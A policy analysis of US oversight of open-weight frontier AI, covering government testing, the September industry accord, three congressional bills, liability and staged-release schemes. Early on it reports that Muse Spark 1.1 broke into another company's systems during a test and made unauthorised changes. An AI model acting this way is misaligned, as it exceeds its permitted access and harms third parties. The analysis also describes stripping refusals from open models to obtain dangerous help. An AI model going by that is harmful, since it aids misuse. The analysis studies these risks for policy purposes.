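In August, MacCarthy used Meta's Muse Spark models to argue against the exclusion. Meta had offered Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, to outside developers since 9 July, and it planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported definition, only version 1.1 could have qualified for the government's review.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the test and given the model access to the internet. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software. But the model had found and exploited a weakness in a system that was not part of the test.

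MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the tests because Meta planned to publish it. The tests exist because a capable model might attack systems it should leave alone, and publishing the weights doesn't remove that risk. If anything, testing matters more for such a model, since Meta can't correct the copies that people download.

The usual objection is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, for help making a dangerous virus, and the model answered. Government reviewers testing the original version might have seen it refuse and wrongly concluded that the model was safe to publish.

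MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave closed models out of the review. The comparison is imperfect because the developer of a closed model can inspect fine-tuning requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Distillation produces a separate model that may be weaker than the original. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards in private and keep all the model's abilities.

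A better reply is that open-weight models should face stricter tests. Suppose a model can complete 40 out of 100 simulated cyberattacks without safeguards, and the government allows a release only if attackers could use the model to complete no more than 10. The developer is deciding whether to keep the model closed or publish its weights.

| How officials test it | Closed release | Open release |
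|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary user would find it | 2 attacks succeed: passes | 3 attacks succeed: passes |
| As a determined attacker could use it | 8 attacks succeed: passes | 40 attacks succeed: fails |

In the second test, testers try to get around the closed model's filters and account bans, but these still stop most attacks. With the open-weight model, testers can switch off any filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Officials measure what an attacker could do with each model after release and apply the same limit to both. The results differ because the closed model has protections that an open-weight model would lose.

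"The same tests" could mean the same procedure or the same question about risk. MacCarthy asks for the same rigorous procedures, but using the same procedure for both models would miss most of the danger from publishing weights. Asking the same question about risk is fairer to the public, though it revives the objection that testing bans the best open models. It would do so in this case, and a developer could reasonably ask the government to show that the limit of 10 reflects real danger.

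The first test is still worth running because it shows how the model might behave when nobody intends harm. Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems without being retrained. Most people who download a model will use it roughly as released, and some will give it access to the internet and important accounts. A test for accidents should imitate those conditions, while a test for misuse should assume someone has removed the safeguards.

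Stricter testing would be expensive if officials had to repeat retraining on the scale OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Thirty days might be enough to remove a model's refusals and run cyber tests, but probably not to retrain it extensively on specialist material. The developer could do that retraining earlier, and officials could then repeat the most important parts.

### The release of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta launched version 1.2 through its own products in August and published a version of its weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that developers can use for coding and other long tasks. The announcement does not mention a government review.

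In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a Meta team explains that the company gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse "without system guardrails", meaning the filters and monitoring around a closed model. Meta also says that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Meta put detailed results in the model card but had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

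The extra training was sensible, but it does not resolve the objection that safeguards can be removed. On the day of the release, Meta's team also supplied software for training the model further. Companies can use it to adapt the model to their own work, but others could use it to train away the refusals. The announcement refers to "strong safeguards" but does not mention tests on a version that Meta had deliberately retrained to be dangerous.

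Meta's earlier reports on its closed models cannot settle the matter either. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged the first Muse Spark safe enough for its own assistant partly because of "deployment safeguards", which published weights would not include. Meta says elsewhere that it tested the model both before and after applying protections. The results from before protections were applied are more informative for deciding whether to publish weights, because the model tested then is closer to what an attacker would have.

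Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta could use these categories for every model, open or closed, but the government's classified tests would directly cover only one category. This is a practical reason for a federal review to use developers' own results, provided that officials can check them.

Muse Spark Open is also small enough to run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. These machines are expensive, but a small company or a criminal group could buy them and avoid commercial hosts. A ban enforced through hosts would therefore be less effective against Muse Spark Open than against the much larger Kimi K3, which makes testing before release more important.

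### The accord and the auditor deadline

In August, officials said they were considering a change to the exclusion, but they do not appear to have announced one since. They have instead asked the largest companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment's main elements as independent audits and strong internal controls.

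The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. They must put minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

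These promises apply to companies, and publishing weights does not exempt a company that signed. They therefore cover Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, which all publish weights. The six signatories do not include Amazon, which published the open-weight model Ergo, or Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. Companies that didn't sign have no such commitment, however capable their open-weight models are.

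The auditors' duties regarding the open-weight models themselves are less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor and the internal team will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". After a company publishes a model's weights, it can monitor this behavior only on its own service and in its own tests. The commitments reported so far contain no special rule for open-weight models and do not require an auditor to approve a model before its developer publishes it.

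An auditor could still do useful work before publication, for example by checking whether Meta had tested its next open model with the safeguards removed. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Meta could hire an auditor on 31 December and publish another model's weights in January, before the auditor had reported.

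## Three bills before Congress: the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The White House review and the companies' September accord are voluntary, but in the second half of 2026 members of Congress proposed three laws that would bind frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

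None of the three bills is law. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Trahan has already revised the FRONTIER Act, so some details of the July version may change. That version would let the Commerce Secretary block the publication of a model's weights in an emergency, but it would not require developers to get approval before publishing them.

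### The draft behind the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with jobs, education and cybersecurity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules for frontier developers closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft added licensed outside verifiers, who would judge whether a large developer's precautions were adequate. It would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models.

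In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed it as written because it would override too many state laws. Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if a verifier judged a developer's precautions inadequate. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice.

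The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would override state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It drops the three-year limit, so the override would be permanent, and adds the Commerce Secretary's emergency power.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, each with all the duties of the group before it.

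| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | A public safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; reports on internal use |
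| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a group. Suppose a company raises money from investors, spends $3 billion on AI in three years and gives its models away, earning only $30 million. It stays in the first group and needs no safety framework or audit. The state laws have a similar gap, with a higher revenue threshold.

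The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

The bill covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Americans. Penalties against such a company would be hard to collect.

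### Release without approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. As in New York and Illinois, registration would involve no judgment about the model. Only verifiers would receive licences under the bill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to licensing in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would instead do most of the testing themselves and describe in their frameworks how they used outside testers.

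Very large developers would face a tougher check. A licensed verifier would report on them at least every six months, assessing whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. The developer would pay a penalty for failing to respond, but the bill does not expressly require it to follow the advice, so it could publish a model's weights even if the verifier advised against it. The bill therefore answers Bullock's question only for emergencies.

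The standard is difficult to apply to open weights. A verifier could count lower prices and independent research as benefits of publication. It should also count what people could do with retrained copies, since the bill defines catastrophic risk and deployment much as the state laws do. But the bill gives no method for weighing cheaper software against a small chance of mass deaths, so competent verifiers could disagree. The standard also sets no ceiling on risk, since a more capable model may bring greater benefits along with greater dangers.

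The Commerce Department could make the standard more definite. It would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would have to review them every year. The department could presumably require any developer that plans to publish weights to test a version of the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though the bill itself does not require this.

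The maximum penalty for breaking a framework is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If a company published weights in violation of its own framework and left them on its site for 100 days, the government could argue for a penalty of up to $100 million. Much as in California, a company could still change its framework before publishing the weights, provided that the new version met the federal minimum and the company explained the change within 30 days.

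### Publishing the weights of a model already in use

The bill's most specific provision on open weights concerns models already available through a service. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a significant change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer must publish a new report before or when it makes such a change.

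If a developer launched a closed model in January and published its weights in June, it would have to publish another report in June. A large developer would have to include the results of any new risk assessments under its framework. The company therefore could not rely on an old report that assumed it could filter requests and ban users. The Commerce Department would write more detailed criteria for what counts as a substantial modification.

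The bill's timing is less helpful because, as under the state laws, a developer can release the report and the weights on the same day. The department can demand an extra assessment from a very large developer at any time to monitor a significant change in risk. It could ask for one before the weights are released if it knew the developer's plans, but the bill doesn't require the developer to announce them.

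Publishing weights would not itself count as a safety incident, since the bill covers only unauthorised access to weights or unauthorised changes to them. "Loss of control" of a model also counts as an incident, but the bill does not define it. The phrase presumably means that a model has escaped its operator's control, since otherwise every open release would become an incident as soon as someone downloaded the weights.

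### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the catastrophe by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control.

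The Secretary may be able to find an imminent catastrophic risk more easily than the term suggests. The bill defines such a risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be near, but the disaster itself may not have to be. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon but nobody is known to be planning an attack, the Secretary could argue that the risk is impending as soon as the company schedules the release of the weights. The company could reply that Congress would hardly call this an emergency power if officials could use it against a danger that might take years to appear.

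An order can target particular means of access and depend on which safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore let a company offer a model through its own monitored service but forbid it to publish the weights. This makes the power more useful for overseeing open-weight models than the bill's few references to weights suggest.

The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days of being served. The company would have 10 days from service to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time, so a model could stay unpublished for years.

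The order would be much weaker after the weights were published. It would apply to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A site that hosts the developer's official download page might fall into the last group. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights and works alone would have no duty under the order, even if it covered their modified copy.

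Those it covers face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, for a wilful violation, up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that reason, as it may have done when it forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Officials might still be able to act for another stated reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military. The change would protect developers from improvised orders but also remove much of the pressure that keeps companies in the voluntary review.

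### What applies inside the company and when

Large developers would have to assess the risks of using their own models internally and send the Commerce Department a summary at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. Verifiers would examine internal use at the largest companies, and an emergency order could stop that use. These rules also matter for open-weight models, because a developer may use a model for months before publishing it, and problems found in that period could still change the decision to release it.

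The bill's provisions would take effect at different times. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the emergency power and the requirement to report on new models would apply immediately, since the text sets no later date for them. The department would have until 28 August to write the main regulations and open a channel for incident reports. Large developers would need frameworks, audits and registration by 1 March 2028. The largest would need a verifier a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work, which might not be until late 2028.

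The override of state laws would also take effect immediately. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" in the three areas, and courts would have to decide whether "new" excludes laws already in force. If it doesn't, developers could go a year with no state or federal duty to have a safety framework.

### A retrained copy causes harm

Suppose all these duties are in force and a very large American developer wants to publish a frontier model. In January, its verifier finds the company's precautions adequate. The company publishes the weights on 1 March. On 1 June, a stranger retrains a copy to remove its refusals and improve its knowledge of viruses. On 10 June, someone uses that copy to release a pathogen, killing 60 people.

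| Step | What the FRONTIER Act would require |
|---|---|
| January: the verifier approves of the precautions | The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report within 30 days |
| 1 March: the company publishes the weights | It publishes its own report on the model by the same day |
| 1 June: the stranger retrains a copy | Nothing from the company; probably nothing from the stranger |
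| 10 June: the attack | The company reports it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model was involved |
| After the attack | The Secretary may order the company to stop distributing the model and modified versions |

The bill's definition leaves unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The bill counts the compute from the original training as well as the fine-tuning, so the modified copy is still a frontier model, however little compute the person used. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a frontier developer as an entity that has trained "such a model", without making clear whether fine-tuning is enough. The more sensible reading is that developers must have used the required compute themselves, because otherwise a hobbyist with one rented chip would have to submit a risk report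 to the government.

As with the state laws, the company's reporting duty raises the question of whether a stranger's version still counts as its model. Again, the better reading is that it does. If the company should have reported on 13 June but waited until 23 June, it could face a penalty of up to $10 million.

If the verifier learned of the retraining before the attack and decided that its January finding no longer held, it would have to file a new report within a week. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would also have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, which could help hospitals prepare.

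The victims would get nothing under the bill itself. Its civil penalties go to the government and apply only to violations of the bill's rules. Families would have to sue under ordinary state injury law, which the FRONTIER Act preserves. The attacker and perhaps the stranger would be the obvious defendants, but neither is likely to have the money to pay damages for 60 deaths.

To win, the families would generally have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. The company could answer that two other people's deliberate acts came between the model's release and the deaths. Its case would be stronger if it had tested a retrained version before release and found it weak. If it had skipped that test, or seen a bad result and published anyway, a jury might be less forgiving. The verifier's approval would help the company, but the bill does not make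 approval a defence.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This removes one reason for them to be careful. Bullock warned that auditors paid by developers may compete to be the least troublesome, held back mainly by the fear of lawsuits. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate precautions and it had not pointed out the problem. That could work, but only if officials are willing to put a verifier out of business.

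States could probably make developers pay more for harm, because the override does not mention liability. A state might hold a developer responsible for damage done by modified versions of its model, even if the developer had been careful. The FRONTIER Act would then leave liability for modified models, the most important question for an open-weight company, to fifty state legislatures.

### What the other two bills would change

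The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline of it on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

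The announcement applies these duties to frontier developers but does not specify how large a company must be to be covered, who the outside checkers would be, or when the duties would start. It does not mention open weights, modified versions, internal use or compensation for victims. Maloy's remark suggests a check before release, but a developer could do this by publishing its test results or by waiting for official approval, which are very different demands for an open-weight developer.

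In the invented case, the company would have a framework and an outside check before 1 March, and would report the attack in June. The emergency authority could stop the company from distributing the model, but whether it could reach the stranger would depend on the same kind of wording that limits the FRONTIER Act. Any civil penalties would punish the company for breaking the rules, and the families would still need another legal basis for compensation.

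The two bills differ most clearly in how they treat the states. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could demand more. A closed developer can offer different versions of its service in different states, but an open-weight developer cannot keep a published file out of California, because anyone in Nevada can pass it on. The strictest large state might therefore set the rule for open releases across the country. Supporters could reply that this is better than a weak national rule that states cannot strengthen.

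Schiff's MONITOR Act would regulate "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. That description leaves open whether a developer would need permission to publish weights or would be liable for altered copies. Schiff's earlier writing gives a better idea of the aim. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and called for a law requiring it.

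If the bill follows that idea, a monitor inside the company could be valuable before 1 March in the invented case, because they would know about the planned release weeks ahead and could ask whether staff had tested a retrained version. By June the monitor could see only what reached the company, such as complaints and news reports. The monitor would also need somebody with the power to act on a reported danger, and for open weights that person would have to act before publication. Having a monitor would not determine who pays the families.

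### Permission to publish and liability afterwards

Jacob Robinson has objected that the SAFE AI draft would end open-weight release in the United States because it combines two rules. A developer would need permission to publish a model and would then be liable for versions that other people modified later. The first rule would delay a release, and the second would make it riskier. Under both, the developer would have to submit to the government's judgment before release and would still be liable if that judgment proved wrong.

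This could matter in a hypothetical case where publishing a model brings a company $40 million in extra business but carries a 1% chance that a modified copy will cause $5 billion of harm.

| Liability rule | Average cost to the company | Does publishing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all harm by modified versions | $50 million | No |
| It pays only if it was careless, which a court finds in one such case in ten | $5 million | Yes |
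| It pays for all harm but has only $200 million to lose | $2 million | Yes |

The first row supports Robinson. The last row shows that even strict liability might not end open release, because a small company can't pay more in damages than it has. Strict liability would instead push publication towards companies too small to compensate anyone, which would be little better for the public. Congress could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers would also struggle to predict what strangers will do with the weights.

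The sponsors' announcement mentions no permit to publish and no liability for modified versions, so it supports neither half of the objection. This doesn't refute Robinson, because such rules can follow from definitions that an announcement leaves out. The objection would be right about a bill that required someone to approve a model before it was deployed or its weights were released, and that made the original developer responsible for later versions no matter how much others had changed them or how careful the developer had been. The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains neither rule.

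*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), written before the SAFE AI draft appeared, accepts that developers should bear some responsibility but argues that open weights divide control among several people, each of whom should be responsible for the part they control. In this view, the developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to publish, the company that builds a product is responsible for what the model may access, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, compares this with drink-driving laws, which place duties on drivers and, in many states, on bars that serve visibly drunk customers.

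Applying this principle to the invented case means asking where the dangerous ability came from. If the model already contained the knowledge needed to make the pathogen and the stranger only removed its refusals, the developer could have foreseen the result, since people remove the refusals from nearly every open-weight model. If the stranger added that knowledge by training the model on specialist virology data, the developer had much less control. The bill's drafters could write this distinction into law, but courts would sometimes find it hard to apply, particularly if the altered copy had disappeared.

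Another reply is that companies already publish weights without immunity from injury claims, as Meta and Amazon both did in 2026. Ordinary liability has therefore not ended open release, though these companies may believe that a court would never hold them liable for a version someone else modified. A statute that made them clearly liable for such versions would change their calculation.

If a developer passed an honest and thorough review, Congress could also protect it by presuming that it had been careful, unless the victims proved that it had hidden something. This would greatly weaken Robinson's objection, but would leave more victims uncompensated unless the government or an industry fund paid them.

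Buytaert would go further and rarely block a release. A government would need clear evidence that publication would make catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act. If an equally capable Chinese model is already available for download, blocking an American one may achieve little. But a government that applied the test to one release at a time would face the "boiling frog" problem again.

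### Free speech and the power to stop publication

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop people from publishing. Whether a rule against publishing weights is a prior restraint depends partly on whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

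Weights look more like the second case. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way they read source code, and the government would object to what the model can do, not to its developer's opinions. A developer could respond that researchers publish weights so that others can study their work. Alan Rozenshtein thinks there is no general right to publish weights, but his view leaves room for protection in particular cases. No court appears to have decided the question for a frontier model.

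In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law and required a censor to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. If judges applied the same procedural standard to model weights, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could fail it, because a provisional order could last 45 days and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency provision itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could use that exception to argue that one particular order violates the developer's right to publish, even if the provision is valid.

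A general licensing rule would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because every developer would have to wait for permission even if its model posed no unusual danger. The FRONTIER Act at least requires a written finding about a particular model before a final order. Liability after publication, the second half of the combination that worries Robinson, can also discourage speech. But it does not stop anyone from publishing, so the First Amendment objection to a permit does not automatically defeat it.

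### Anthropic's alternative: asking a judge first

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale the FRONTIER Act requires. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test companies and their models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

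Anthropic's bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to block a release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). This is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary would act first and a court would review the final order later, overturning it only if it was unlawful or unreasonable.

Going to a judge first fits better with the courts' suspicion of prior restraints, and would protect a developer from an official who disliked open models. It would also take time, and delay matters far more for open weights. If a closed model launches while a judge is considering the evidence, the judge can still order the company to withdraw it. But if an evaluator finishes its work on 7 March and reports a grave danger on 10 March, within its deadline, the company could have published the weights on 9 March, and a court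 order could not recall the copies already downloaded.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained sensible policies the company had advocated since June. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

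The FRONTIER Act would not fully solve the timing problem either. Its verifiers also have 72 hours to alert the Secretary, and a developer can publish its report and its weights together. Requiring developers to give two weeks' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights would let officials prepare an order or a court case while either could still work.

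## Staged release: widening access as evidence comes in

Some developers already leave time between announcing a model and publishing its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, while Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3. In a staged release, the developer uses this time to widen access in steps, checking the evidence before each one. A start-up, a think tank and a Chinese developer have each helped to design such a scheme, and all three schemes are voluntary.

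### From monitored access to published weights

Thinking Machines Lab is an American start-up led by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. It released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026 and explained its approach to release about two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

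| Kind of access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | Selected defenders | Finding and fixing weaknesses before others have the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Direct study of the weights | Vetted safety researchers | Learning how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
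| Monitored use through a service | The public | Spotting patterns of misuse |
| Published weights | Anyone | Full control over one's own copy |

The order can vary, and a model may never reach the last row. The fine-tuning step is unusual because customers retrain the model with their own data but never receive the weights. Thinking Machines argues for this step on safety grounds, but it also has a commercial interest in it because it sells such a service, called Tinker.

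Before widening access, the company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens when someone removes the safeguards. It also asks whether the outside world is ready, such as whether organisations can patch their systems in time. If the answers are bad, it keeps the model at its current step and may reconsider when defences improve. The company makes this decision alone. It admits it has not settled what evidence justifies a step, what should prevent one, or how to measure readiness, and it has promised a more detailed framework.

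Inkling's release hardly tested the staged approach. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published the full weights at launch and held back only those of a smaller version until it had finished testing. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more demanding because OpenAI also trained its model in biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes only removing the refusals.

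A lighter test is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier. But outsiders don't know how the company would treat a model that did worse. They also had little to check at launch. Willison (2026) found in *Inkling* that the model's documentation was much shorter than American developers usually provide.

### Tiers that outsiders define

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sort models into tiers by how safe their developers can show them to be. They expect most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this to UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving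 the weights. A model that cannot be released safely, they write, "must not be released at all".

The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a release is safe, with evidence for each claim. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. They could also work with intelligence agencies to write guidance that draws on classified evidence without revealing it. Governments would enforce the resulting standards. If the evidence is bad, the model would stay in a more restricted tier or remain unreleased. Özcan and colleagues don't specify who would approve a particular release or how long the decision could take.

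Verified downloads are the weakest part of the scheme, because every approved researcher holds a complete copy. Suppose 500 people have the weights and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, through carelessness or theft. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%, and one leak is enough to make the model public. A sandbox avoids this risk, but researchers who need to examine or change the model's internals may find it too limited.

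### Green, yellow and red models

Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, wrote the third scheme with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Finding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if people modify the model maliciously | Publishes the weights |
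| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Widens access in stages, limits it to vetted users, or offers the model through a service while it investigates |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Developers choose a zone by weighing where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what its most dangerous modified version could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model in the yellow zone in 2026 could therefore be in the green zone in 2028 if defences improve. Tse and colleagues set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

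They also point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so it isn't enough to ask what an unskilled person could do with the original model.

The developer's own risk committees and review boards still make the decision. The framework gives no formula for combining the four judgments, so a company that wants to publish could take an optimistic view of society's defences. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others respond, for example by tracing modified versions and working with the sites that host them.

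Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, after what it called two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service.

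Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay is an important precedent, but Z.ai announced its length before finishing the tests, so the timing of the release depended at least as much on a preset schedule as on the evidence.

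### Using the delay to prepare

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in closed models. A planned delay means preparing defences in the months before open-weight models catch up, and possibly extending that period by withholding some weights. NTIA's 2024 idea of a "policymaking runway" was similar, but was mainly meant to give officials time to decide on restrictions.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that policy concentrated too much on changing what AI models can do or how they spread, and too little on helping society adapt to them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, developed the point in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to track chips, guard weights and build in safeguards so that models terrorists could misuse would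 not spread at all.

Toner agreed with them about the danger but thought their solution would fail. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If a government wants to stop everyone from having a model that can help a novice make smallpox, it will have to watch more people with smaller computers every year. Toner compared this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until officials have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

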